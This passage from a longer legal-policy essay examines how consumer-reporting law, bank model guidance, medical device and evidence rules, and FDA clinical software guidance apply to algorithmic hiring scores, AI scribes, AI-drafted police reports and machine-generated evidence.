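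Judges had already split over a similar distinction. In *McCalmont v. FNMA*, an unpublished 2017 Ninth Circuit decision about the same software, the majority allowed a borrower's claim to proceed. Judge Bea dissented, partly because the findings showed only whether a loan was eligible for purchase and so, in Bea's view, communicated no information about the borrowers.

*Zabriskie* is a doubtful example of regulatory arbitrage. Fannie Mae had a real interest in which loans it bought, and neither opinion describes it as designing the software to escape the Act. The decision still left a gap because, as Lasnik noted, the couple had nobody else to sue. In *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment*, a federal court later treated *Zabriskie* as decisive against James Banneck, another borrower who complained of inaccurate findings. Banneck had also alleged that Fannie Mae prohibited lenders from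 giving consumers a copy of the findings.

An intent test works better when a company actually restricts how customers use its reports. Both opinions in *Zabriskie* discuss *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*, in which another appeals court held that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency. The company had forbidden subscribers to use its reports for credit or hiring checks and had taken steps to enforce the ban, so the uses it permitted matched its stated purpose. Fannie Mae, by contrast, knew that many lenders turned borrowers away after a cautionary recommendation.

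### Eightfold's match score

Eightfold AI sells hiring software to large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025. The application link contained Eightfold's web address. She received no interview. In January 2026 she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court on behalf of everyone in the same position.

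The software gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Kistler and Bhaumik describe how it works, drawing on Eightfold's engineering posts. A language model first compares the job description with the applicant's profile. It can detect possible similarities between differently titled jobs, such as machine learning engineer at a financial technology firm and data scientist at an insurer. The software then calculates features such as overlap in skills, fit in seniority, likely future job titles, the chance that the applicant would join such a company, and resemblance to the hiring manager and to people who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past candidate-job pairings combines these features into a prediction. The employer sees a ranked list. According to the complaint, employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates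 and often discard the others before a person has read their applications.

The plaintiffs argue that the score and its accompanying profile are a consumer report because the information bears on personal characteristics and employers use it as a factor in hiring. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that the software labelled applicants "team player" or "introvert". If the plaintiffs are right, Eightfold needed certifications from employers before supplying the scores, and applicants should have received notice, a copy of the report and a chance to dispute errors. The National Law Review points out that the plaintiffs would not have to prove that the algorithm was biased.

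In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software that employers build into their own personnel systems for internal use, and that the Act does not cover software that analyses what applicants themselves provide. Eightfold has also denied that it collects data from social media, according to Fisher Phillips. The plaintiffs cite its privacy policy, which they say names LinkedIn, GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow as sources. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as data that applicants provide, since a person who publishes a LinkedIn profile has shared it intentionally, though perhaps not with an employer's scoring software.

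Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for northern California on 2 March, according to AI CERTs. On 1 October, Mills (2026) still described the consumer-report theory as undecided in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

*Zabriskie* binds that court on federal law, but it may help Eightfold less than it first appears. Fannie Mae won because it produced the findings for its own purpose, deciding what to buy. Eightfold does not hire PayPal's product managers, and the Match Score has no obvious purpose except to help employers choose among applicants. Eightfold therefore has to rely more on the question the Ninth Circuit left undecided, which is whether the software's maker or its customer assembles and evaluates the data.

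Lasnik's reasoning on that point would not clearly favour either side. Eightfold's alleged use of outside data resembles Fannie Mae's fetching of credit reports. But Lasnik also relied on Fannie Mae's stake in the findings, and contrasted the company with Google, which has no interest in what its search engine finds for a user. Eightfold likewise has no evident stake in which applicant gets the job. The plaintiffs' most useful allegation may be that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate other people for other jobs. If that is true, Eightfold is very different from the seller in the 1997 FTC letter, who had no further connection to the information.

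Eightfold also describes the Match Score as the fit between a candidate and a job, and "not a stand-alone score for a candidate". This resembles Bea's view that Fannie Mae's findings were about a loan and not about the borrowers. The distinction seems weak in both cases. If two people apply for the same job and get different scores, the difference must come from something about them. The National Law Review mentions another possible defence, an exemption for information solely about dealings between the consumer and whoever makes the report. That exemption would fit poorly if Eightfold draws on data from elsewhere.

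Discrimination law makes it harder for vendors of hiring software to leave responsibility with their customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that Workday's screening tools reject people because of age, race, sex or disability. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court allowed them to sue Workday as an agent of the employers. The ruling at least divides responsibility by who made each choice, since it covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening on criteria that an employer chose. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

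### A withdrawn circular and a 1970 statute

The plaintiffs' reading of the Act was briefly close to the government's own. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the Act, issued the circular *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024). It said employers could not use scores for workers and job applicants, or other third-party consumer reports, without following the Act. In an accompanying statement, the CFPB said employers had to get workers' consent, be open about the data behind adverse decisions and let workers dispute errors.

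The circular also challenged the software-seller defence, in passages that Kistler and Bhaumik quote. It said a developer could "assemble" or "evaluate" information by collecting consumer data to train a scoring algorithm, or by generating scores with data from anyone other than the employer receiving them, including the developer's other customers.

That reading makes the Act's duties depend on where the data come from. The Act might not cover a vendor that built its score entirely from one employer's files, even if the score led to as many rejections as Eightfold's. The source is still relevant to what the Act protects, because an applicant knows what she wrote in her application but cannot correct outside data she has never seen.

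On 12 May 2025 the CFPB announced that it was withdrawing the circular, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance on protecting workers*. The circular was one of many documents in the same notice. NT Lakis, a law firm, reports that the bureau told people not to rely on the withdrawn documents and said it would not enforce them, although it might reinstate some after further review. The withdrawal did not change the Act, so applicants can still sue under it, but they have lost an official interpretation to cite. That could matter, since the *Zabriskie* majority found the FTC's guidance persuasive because it followed the statute's wording.

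Critics of the Eightfold lawsuit object that it stretches an old law. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to frame an AI-generated score as a consumer report under a statute that long predates algorithmic hiring. The objection has a legal basis in *Zabriskie*, where the majority acknowledged that courts should read the Act generously in favour of consumers, but quoted a Supreme Court warning against assuming that whatever serves a statute's main aim "must be the law". Congress can extend the Act's duties to hiring software, and adapt them, if it wants to.

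Some of the duties would need adapting. The Zabriskies could have disproved a foreclosure with their sale documents. An applicant who scores 2.5 out of 5 can correct a wrong job title, but has no document to prove that the right score was 4. Penalties also grow with the number of applicants. For a million applicants, damages of $100 to $1,000 each would total $100 million to $1 billion, but only if the violations were wilful.

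But the Act's wording also helps the applicants. The Act uses the terms "evaluating", "personal characteristics" and "employment purposes", and it has no exemption for AI. Congress also knew about computers in 1970. The complaint quotes a warning from the debates that people's lives and characters could become "impersonal 'blips'" in "a stolid and unthinking machine". Bloomberg Government published an argument that the Act's duties can apply whether a recruiter, a fixed set of rules or a machine-learning model makes the decision, as long as consumer report data influence it.

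The objection seems stronger against a vendor that only processes an employer's own applications than against one that adds information from elsewhere. Whether Eightfold adds such information is disputed. The answer matters because, as Mills notes, state lawmakers have so far concentrated on bias audits of hiring tools, whereas the Act would give individual applicants rights to see and correct information. Europe's highest court has instead held that a credit score can itself be a decision.

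### Models and tools inside banks

A bank that scores its own borrowers usually does not have a consumer reporting agency's duties to them for that score, so much of the checking happens under bank supervision. Supervisors mainly want to prevent losses from bad models, and borrowers benefit only indirectly. Under this supervision, a "model" needs validation, but a simpler calculation, often called a "tool", may not.

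SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main American guidance on bank models for fifteen years. It defined a model, roughly, as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. Supervisors expected banks to validate their models by having people somewhat independent of the developers examine the reasoning, monitor performance and compare predictions with outcomes.

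Many calculations are harder to classify than the 12% default estimate, which clearly comes from a model, or a borrower's debts divided by her income, which clearly does not. Suppose a bank's spreadsheet awards 20 points for a steady job and deducts 15 for a missed payment. The arithmetic is trivial, but the weights reflect a judgement about who will repay. A department that wants to avoid validation can emphasise the arithmetic and call the spreadsheet a tool.

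On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text appears with the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), letter SR 26-2. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that it sets no enforceable standards. The regulators also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 guidance for examiners on assessing credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

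The revised guidance distinguishes models from tools more explicitly. According to My Daily Executive's *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), it excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes (fixed rules that always give the same answer for the same input). This exclusion is reasonable because much of validation consists of comparing predictions with what later happened, and a fixed rule often makes no prediction to compare.

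But fixed rules can also do serious harm. The rule that turned code 9 into a foreclosure was deterministic, and it misreported the Zabriskies' short sale every time that code appeared. Running a few known short sales through the program would have exposed the error. A bank with a similar rule in its own software could classify it as outside the guidance, at least if the rule were not part of a larger model. The lender's 10% cut-off is also a fixed rule, and a bank might leave it out of validation for the same reason.

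The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators said they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", American Banker reports. The guidance still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to a conventional statistical model that estimates a 12% risk of default, but not to a language model that reads the same application and writes "about 12%".

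The incentive for regulatory arbitrage here may be small, because the guidance a bank would escape is not enforceable, and fair-lending and credit-reporting laws apply whichever technology it uses. The two systems would also often disagree about the same borrower, so the judgment would not really be the same. Leung (2026), in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI model risk separately. American Banker observes that until they issue something more, banks must work out many of the questions themselves. One such question arises when a language model summarises an applicant's bank statements and a conventional model uses the summary to estimate her risk. If the summary leaves out her second income, validators who examine only the conventional model may find nothing wrong with it.

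## Records: AI-written notes and machine-generated evidence

An AI summary of an applicant's bank statements is both an input to the lender's next model and a record in her file. Anyone who opens the file later will read the summary as a description of her finances, and may never learn that software wrote it. Hospitals, police forces and courts now handle AI-written records too. Most of the rules they follow assume that a responsible person has checked the text, but don't specify how to check it.

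### What a judgment loses in a file

Suppose a man tells his doctor that his chest has felt tight since he moved a sofa, and mentions that his father had a heart attack at about his age. An AI system listening to the appointment writes "muscular chest pain after lifting". That is probably correct, but it is a judgment, and the note doesn't show whether it came from the doctor's examination, the patient's suggestion, or the software putting two remarks together. It also doesn't show how sure anyone was. The note leaves out both the possibility of a heart problem and the father's history, the detail most likely to have reminded a later reader of that possibility.

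If the man comes back a month later and sees another doctor, she will find muscular pain listed among his past conditions. The inference is now recorded as a fact, although nobody decided that it should be.

Doctors have always shortened their notes, but when they write the notes themselves, they choose what to leave out, and a colleague can ask them about it. A doctor who signs a note drafted by software may not have noticed what it left out. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) quotes two British general practitioners on what such notes lose. One wrote that they "don't capture the uncertainty and art of general practice". The other complained that they make every consultation look the same, so reviewing them means less.

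Mistakes in the note can spread because so many people work from it. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) lists staff handovers, billing codes, later treatment and legal proceedings among the things that depend on it. Ekstrom gives a missed warning symptom and a remark credited to the wrong speaker as examples of possible errors, and presents them as plausible and testable, not as established harms. The concern draws on automation bias research about software that makes a specific recommendation, and it is still unclear how far the findings apply to software that writes the account of the appointment.

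### Transcripts, summaries and the medical device line

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Speech recognition turns the sound into words, another component identifies who said what, and a large language model writes the summary. In the example, the first two stages would have kept the mention of the father's heart attack, and the third left it out.

*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) compares guidance from British health authorities, which treat these stages differently. NHS England, the national body for the health service in England, advised in April 2025 that a product which only produces easily verified transcripts is probably not a medical device, while generative AI that summarises probably is. NHS Scotland went further in July 2025, saying that products which summarise should be at least Class I devices and are often Class II.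 British makers can generally certify Class I devices themselves, whereas Class II devices need an assessment by an outside body, so a scribe could count as a medical device and still have had little independent checking.

There are good reasons for the division. A doctor can compare a transcript with the recording, and a wrong word often looks wrong. To check a summary, she has to remember what it omits. Summarising also involves deciding what matters clinically, which is a large part of a doctor's job. But an error in a transcript could do more harm than a clumsy summary. Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, warned about scribes that confuse "does" and "does not", and that mistake in a sentence about blood thinners could hurt a patient.

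American law draws a similar line. The Cures Act excludes software for electronic patient records from device regulation only if, among other conditions, it is not meant to interpret or analyse those records for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe's maker can argue that a summary only restates what people said in the room. That argument gets weaker if the product proposes diagnoses, which would bring in the separate American test for software that supports clinical decisions. Official American guidance on scribes seems scarce. Atiku found 13 official documents that deal with them directly, all from Britain, Canada or Australia, although the search was not exhaustive.

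American health systems have nevertheless adopted scribes quickly, and have judged them largely by the time they save. Ekstrom reports that Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider, saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation in ten weeks across more than 7,000 physicians. That is about 14 minutes per physician per week. Ekstrom also examined six published evaluations of scribes in real use, and none made a structured comparison of AI-written notes with human-written ones.

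A product can also come to count as a medical device after a hospital has bought it. Atiku describes how a scribe might start with transcription and later add summaries, suggested billing codes or referral letters, any of which could change its legal status. Hywel Dda warned that tools could become "unusable until certified" if organisations signed contracts before anyone had confirmed the classification.

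There is no evidence here that makers hide the summarising function to escape device rules, and doing so would be strange, because the summary is what most doctors want from the product. By Weisbach's reasoning about tax lines, summarising is therefore a fairly robust place to draw the line. A maker cannot give it up to avoid review as easily as a lender can add a confirmation click. But this holds only if regulators look at what the software does, since a maker could keep the function and describe it as "note formatting".

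### A draft until a clinician signs

Official guidance relies mainly on the clinician to catch an AI scribe's errors, whether or not the scribe is classed as a medical device. To find out what the guidance requires, Atiku analysed 74 English-language documents from governments, regulators and official health organisations. Atiku kept 38 of 100 screened candidates, added 39 through further searching, and then removed two duplicates and a document in French. Thirteen of the documents are about scribes. The other 61 cover subjects such as medical devices, privacy and AI in public bodies, and Atiku used them only where they would plausibly apply to a scribe.

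Atiku read every document in full and coded passages under 17 headings, including consent, verification and incident reporting. On a second pass, Atiku discarded 344 of the 714 original codings. That shows some care, but also how much depended on one person's reading, since no second researcher coded the documents.

Across the documents, Atiku identified a convention of treating AI-written text as provisional until a clinician reviews and signs it. The study calls this the "drafting fiction". Like other legal fictions, it is something people agree to treat as true because doing so settles who is responsible. The word "fiction" does not imply bad faith.

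Organisations use the convention for different purposes. Royal Devon, an English hospital trust, reassures patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". Ontario's privacy commissioner expects the software to flag unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health says the AI scribe is "not responsible for the notes", which leaves the clinician responsible. Guidance in Manitoba calls for a label such as "Generated by" with the scribe's name, the only one of these measures that shows a later reader where the text came from.

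The documents are much less clear about what a review involves. Few of the documents on scribes say how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect the time for it. Atiku found that the standards also do not specify whether the clinician should compare the summary with her memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient's own account. The guidance rarely says when an invented or missing detail must be reported as an incident.

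In the survey by Blease and colleagues, about two-thirds of the GPs who used scribes saw at least 26 patients a day. With 26 notes to check, a doctor who spent two minutes on each would need 52 minutes, and one who spent ten seconds would need just over four. Both could truthfully say that they had looked at every note, and their signatures would look the same in the file. The record is similarly uninformative when the loan officer confirms a refusal after four seconds.

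Clinicians may also have to keep relearning which errors to look for. A National Health Service (NHS) centre in south-west England tested several AI scribes and found errors in summaries from all of them, according to Atiku. It also found that accuracy changed over time because suppliers regularly updated their algorithms.

Atiku's study is about official documents, so it cannot show how carefully clinicians check notes in practice. It also left out advice from membership bodies such as the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association, because they do not regulate their members. That advice may contain some of the missing detail on how to review a note.

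### How often the notes are wrong

Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Among these users, 32% said they found errors often or always, and 44% said they found them in 10% to 30% of their notes. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 14% rated them significant to critical. Users most often reported extra errors when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's first language was not English (31%).

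These figures come from doctors' own reports and count only the errors they noticed. A doctor who skims her notes will report fewer errors than one who reads them closely, even if both use the same scribe. Among users, 16% said they corrected a tenth of their notes or fewer, but the survey doesn't show whether their software worked well or they checked the notes lightly. The respondents were also volunteers from an online network, who may be keener on technology than most GPs.

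A better measure would compare notes with recordings. Ekstrom reports that systematic analyses of this kind are still rare. The few that exist found frequent omissions, and accuracy fell as appointments became more complex. These findings are worrying for a system that depends on a clinician's signature, because omissions are the errors a reader is least likely to spot, and notes on complex patients have the most information to leave out.

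The case for lighter review is also fairly strong. Of the GPs who used scribes, 55% rated the notes as better than standard documentation, 80% spent less time on paperwork and 70% reported less mental effort. Without a scribe, a tired doctor often types the note from memory, and the survey did not measure how often those notes are wrong. Heavy device review could leave patients with worse records if it kept good scribes off the market. Comparing AI-written and human-written notes against the same recordings would help settle the matter, and would cost much less than a clinical trial.

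### AI-drafted police reports

Police officers have begun to use similar software. Draft One, made by the American company Axon, drafts a report from an officer's body camera audio, and the officer edits and signs it. Prosecutors may rely on the report when deciding whether to charge someone. The officer may also reread it before testifying, perhaps a year later, when the software's wording is hard to separate from memory.

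In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep its original drafts. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to spare police and prosecutors trouble over disclosure. Without the original draft, a defence lawyer cannot tell which sentences the officer wrote, or whether the officer changed anything.

Two American states passed disclosure laws for AI-written police reports in 2025. Utah's law requires a notice on reports that contain AI-generated text, and the officer must certify that the report is accurate. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, also requires police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report and to record which footage the software used. Keeping the draft is the more useful requirement for checking how officers review the text, because comparing drafts with final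 reports would reveal if an officer had signed 200 of them without changing a word.

### When a machine's conclusion reaches court without an expert

Such records can end up in court, where the amount of review also depends on the form of the evidence. In American federal courts, an expert's opinion must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

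If an expert testifies that facial recognition software matched the defendant to a man in a dark security video, Rule 702 applies, and the defence can ask how often the software errs with images that dark. But the prosecution might instead call the clerk who ran the program and offer the printout. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the judge who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, describes a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The report concludes that Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" to evidence offered this way.

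Other rules only partly fill the gap. A party can certify under Rule 902(13) that a printout came from a particular program, but this does not show that the program's output was correct. The hearsay rule restricts testimony about what people said outside court, not what a program produced. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin finds no rule that squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

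This situation fits the four-part test for regulatory arbitrage better than most in medicine or lending. The software reaches the same conclusion either way, the review differs, and the party offering the evidence chooses the form. Whether the effect is the same depends on the jurors, who might discount a printout that nobody can explain, or trust it more than an expert because it seems impartial. Saving money may be a motive for using a printout instead of an expert. The criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) points out that experts are expensive and that government agencies often adopt technology to cut costs.

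State judges have been strict when parties had to show that AI evidence was reliable. Materials from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) describe two cases, *Puloka* and *Weber*, in states that require scientific evidence to be generally accepted in its field. Both courts found no evidence that the AI-generated material met this standard. In both cases the material reached the court through an expert, which gave the judges an obvious occasion to ask about its reliability.

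### Proposed Rule 707

The federal committee responded with a proposed rule, which it released for public comment in August 2025. Under the original text, quoted by Law360, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if Rule 702 would govern the same evidence from a witness. The proposal exempted "basic scientific instruments".

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed proposed Rule 707 to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards on human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. Furman's report describes the comments overall as mixed.

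Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The trial lawyers' group AAJ (2026) contrasted a Google Maps search with a mercury thermometer. The committee had listed the thermometer as a simple instrument, although it isn't a machine that generates data. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, expected courts to use good sense and apply the rule only to output that imitates human thinking. AAJ doubted they would do so consistently. AAJ's concern is reasonable, since a lawyer who must prove the reliability of every digital map or timestamp has less time for evidence that could really mislead a jury.

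Others considered the rule premature. The Justice Department had cast the committee's only dissenting vote, the National Law Review reports. It argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. It also argued that the new rule addressed speculative future needs, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026). But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A lack of reported disputes would not prove them wrong, because a defendant who does not know that software produced a conclusion has no reason to challenge it.

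IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had dealt with a challenge claiming that evidence was a deepfake, a realistic AI forgery. That supports waiting before writing a rule on forgeries, which the committee is considering separately. But the figure is easy to misapply to Rule 707, which covers conclusions that parties openly present as an AI system's. It provides almost no evidence of how often parties offer them.

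Some critics feared that the rule would make matters worse by creating a formal route for AI output without an expert, which would make that route look legitimate. NACDL argued that the rule would encourage parties to remove experts from trials and would leave judges to assess the technology without an expert's help. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) also predicted more unreliable evidence.

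In *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), a Florida business lawyer raises the more basic objection that AI outputs are neither testimony nor human opinion. The lawyer is right about the form, but a jury can use a facial recognition match for the same purpose whether a person presents it or it arrives as a printout. A witness quoted in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) agreed that standards were needed but wanted the committee to write them for machines, instead of asking judges to adapt language meant for human experts.

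### The May 2026 redraft and the October meeting

The committee considered several redrafts at its meeting on 7 May 2026 and preferred one that answers many of these complaints.

| | August 2025 proposal | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Machine-generated evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Main exception | Basic scientific instruments | Facts a court can accept without proof |
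| Need for an expert | None stated | Ordinarily needed to explain how the system reliably produced the result |
| Notice to the other side | None stated | Reasonable notice before the evidence comes in |

The redraft allows other proof of reliability only in "exceptional circumstances". The draft commentary mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. It would also have judges consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the other side can access it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude the output, although an expert could overcome the problem by presenting validation studies.

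Under the redraft, a party would save much less money by leaving out the expert, because it would normally need one to persuade the judge, though it might not need one in front of the jury. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that works on civil litigation rules, asks whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The draft commentary acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

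The new definition of AI, which comes from a 2020 statute, may create another gap. It covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", while the EU's list of outputs also includes content, such as text. A lawyer could argue that an AI-written summary of a witness interview is content and so falls outside the American definition, even if the summary contains a judgment about what happened. A court might reject the argument, since language models work by predicting words, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by naming generated text in the definition.

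The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment. It wanted technology experts to examine the text first and help it judge whether any rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* described the decision as a dramatic delay. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gave 15 October as the date for the session with experts.

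The committee met that day in Boston. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, at which an OpenAI policy lawyer said she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Rule 707's prospects look poor. Bellin's abstract, posted the same day, says the proposal did not survive public comment, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Both descriptions go further than the committee did in May, since Furman's report only postponed the rule. A revived redraft would still need another round of public comment.

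Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. An officer could then no longer simply repeat ChatGPT's answer, but courts could still admit AI statements under suitable exceptions. Furman's report had treated hearsay law as a poor fit because the usual hearsay remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

Much would depend on the exceptions. One existing exception admits records that an organisation routinely makes and keeps, unless the other side shows a reason to distrust them. A hospital note drafted by an AI scribe and signed by a doctor could well qualify. The patient's lawyer would then have to show why the note was untrustworthy, perhaps without knowing that software had written it.

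## Advice: medical software that supports a clinician

Software can also advise the doctor who reads the note, for instance by recommending an antibiotic or estimating the patient's risk of a heart attack. The doctor can disagree with the advice, and American law gives that freedom a lot of weight. Since the Cures Act, some software that helps clinicians make decisions has not counted as a medical device, so its makers can sell it without the FDA's permission. Software must meet all four of the law's criteria to be excluded.

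### The four criteria

The first criterion is that the software must not be meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment that takes measurements from the body. The FDA points out that it has regulated products that do this for many years. The criterion also has a practical basis, because a doctor can question a radiologist's written finding but can't easily check how software turned a day's worth of heartbeats into "irregular rhythm".

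The FDA treats a single laboratory blood glucose result as ordinary medical information and frequent readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern. It accepts that the two lie on a continuum. In one of its examples, five consecutive intervals between heartbeats are already a pattern, and the software that analyses them is a device.

Under the second criterion, the software must display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or general, such as clinical guidelines. The FDA takes this to mean information that clinicians might share when they discuss a case, provided that accepted sources support its relevance. The criterion seems intended to limit the software to information that a clinician already knows how to judge.

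The third criterion requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA interprets this to mean that the software may influence the professional's decision but must not replace or direct their judgment. The exclusion assumes that someone with training and other knowledge of the patient will consider the advice before it affects the patient. However, the FDA defines "professional" broadly, including social workers, dentists and technologists as well as doctors. A technologist and a heart specialist would bring very different knowledge to the same cardiac recommendation.

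The fourth criterion is meant to ensure that this person can meaningfully check the software's advice. The maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. Two of the FDA's examples show that this criterion can decide whether a program is a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank drugs for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match her patient and lists the drugs' warnings. The depression program is a device because it leaves these out.

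Congress also let the health secretary bring a software function back under device law by finding, after notice and a comment period, that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria, and on 29 January it reissued the new text with a small correction. It did not ask for public comment before replacing the guidance, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

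In 2022 the FDA held that software failed the third criterion if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The law firm Covington says this worked badly when only one option made clinical sense, because makers still seemed to need a list. A maker could have kept its exemption by adding a second-best drug below the best one, which would have changed the product's legal status without making patients safer. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

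The new policy removes a bad incentive, but, as Covington notes, the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors could often reasonably disagree about that choice, and the software's maker is the first to decide whether there is only one good answer. A single recommendation may also give a busy doctor less reason to think of alternatives.

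The FDA also deleted its 2022 statement that software giving a risk probability or score for a specific disease fails the third criterion. The new guidance lists several risk scores among the products the FDA will leave alone. A score that needed FDA permission on 5 January could do without it a day later, with no change to its code. The new policy is defensible if the old rule was too strict, but it wasn't a response to safer software.

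The changes to the expected disclosure are harder to assess. The FDA still recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also wants the doctor to see when information about a patient is missing or unexpected. But it now asks for detail "appropriate for the intended user" and warns against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with complex or proprietary algorithms to welcome this. Doctors are more likely to read a shorter explanation, which could reduce the risk to patients, but the risk could increase if the maker leaves out, for example, that the model performs poorly for older women.

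The remaining change moved the discussion of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, from the third criterion to the fourth. The FDA reasons that urgency makes this bias worse because the doctor has no time to consider other information. The discussion fits better under the fourth criterion, because haste stops people from checking a suggestion but does not turn it into an order. Little has changed in practice, since software for time-critical decisions is still a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The complaint about the citation is fair, but weak support does not show that the concern is wrong.

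### Software the FDA chooses not to regulate

Software that meets all four criteria is not legally a device. The FDA still considers a program that gives a single recommendation to be a device, because it fails the third criterion, but does not intend to enforce the requirements. The agency used the same "enforcement discretion" for years with laboratory-developed tests.

Summaries of the guidance sometimes blur the line between software that is not a device and software for which the FDA exercises enforcement discretion. Cooley writes that software with a single recommendation can be considered "non-device". The distinction hardly matters to a maker launching next month, which can sell without review either way, but it could matter a good deal in a few years. The FDA can withdraw its discretion by revising the guidance, which does not bind it anyway, but it cannot rewrite the four criteria.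 Gonzalez and Newberger wonder why the agency did not read the third criterion more broadly, and note that the agency's approach lets it change course.

If the FDA changed course, the dispute could end up in court, as it did with laboratory tests. The statute speaks of "recommendations", and according to Covington, many people believe the FDA went beyond what Congress intended when it relied on the plural to require a list. If a judge agreed, software that gives a single recommendation could fall outside the definition of a device, and the FDA would have no enforcement discretion to withdraw. FDA review would not protect patients under either arrangement.

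### A heart risk score and its variants

The FDA's first example of a product it will leave alone is software that predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, for a professional to consider. It uses the patient's weight, current and past smoking, blood pressure and blood level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Suppose it estimates a 58-year-old man's ten-year risk at 18%. His doctor can compare that with what she knows about him, look up the guidelines and discuss treatment at his next appointment.

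Fairly small alterations would change the software's status:

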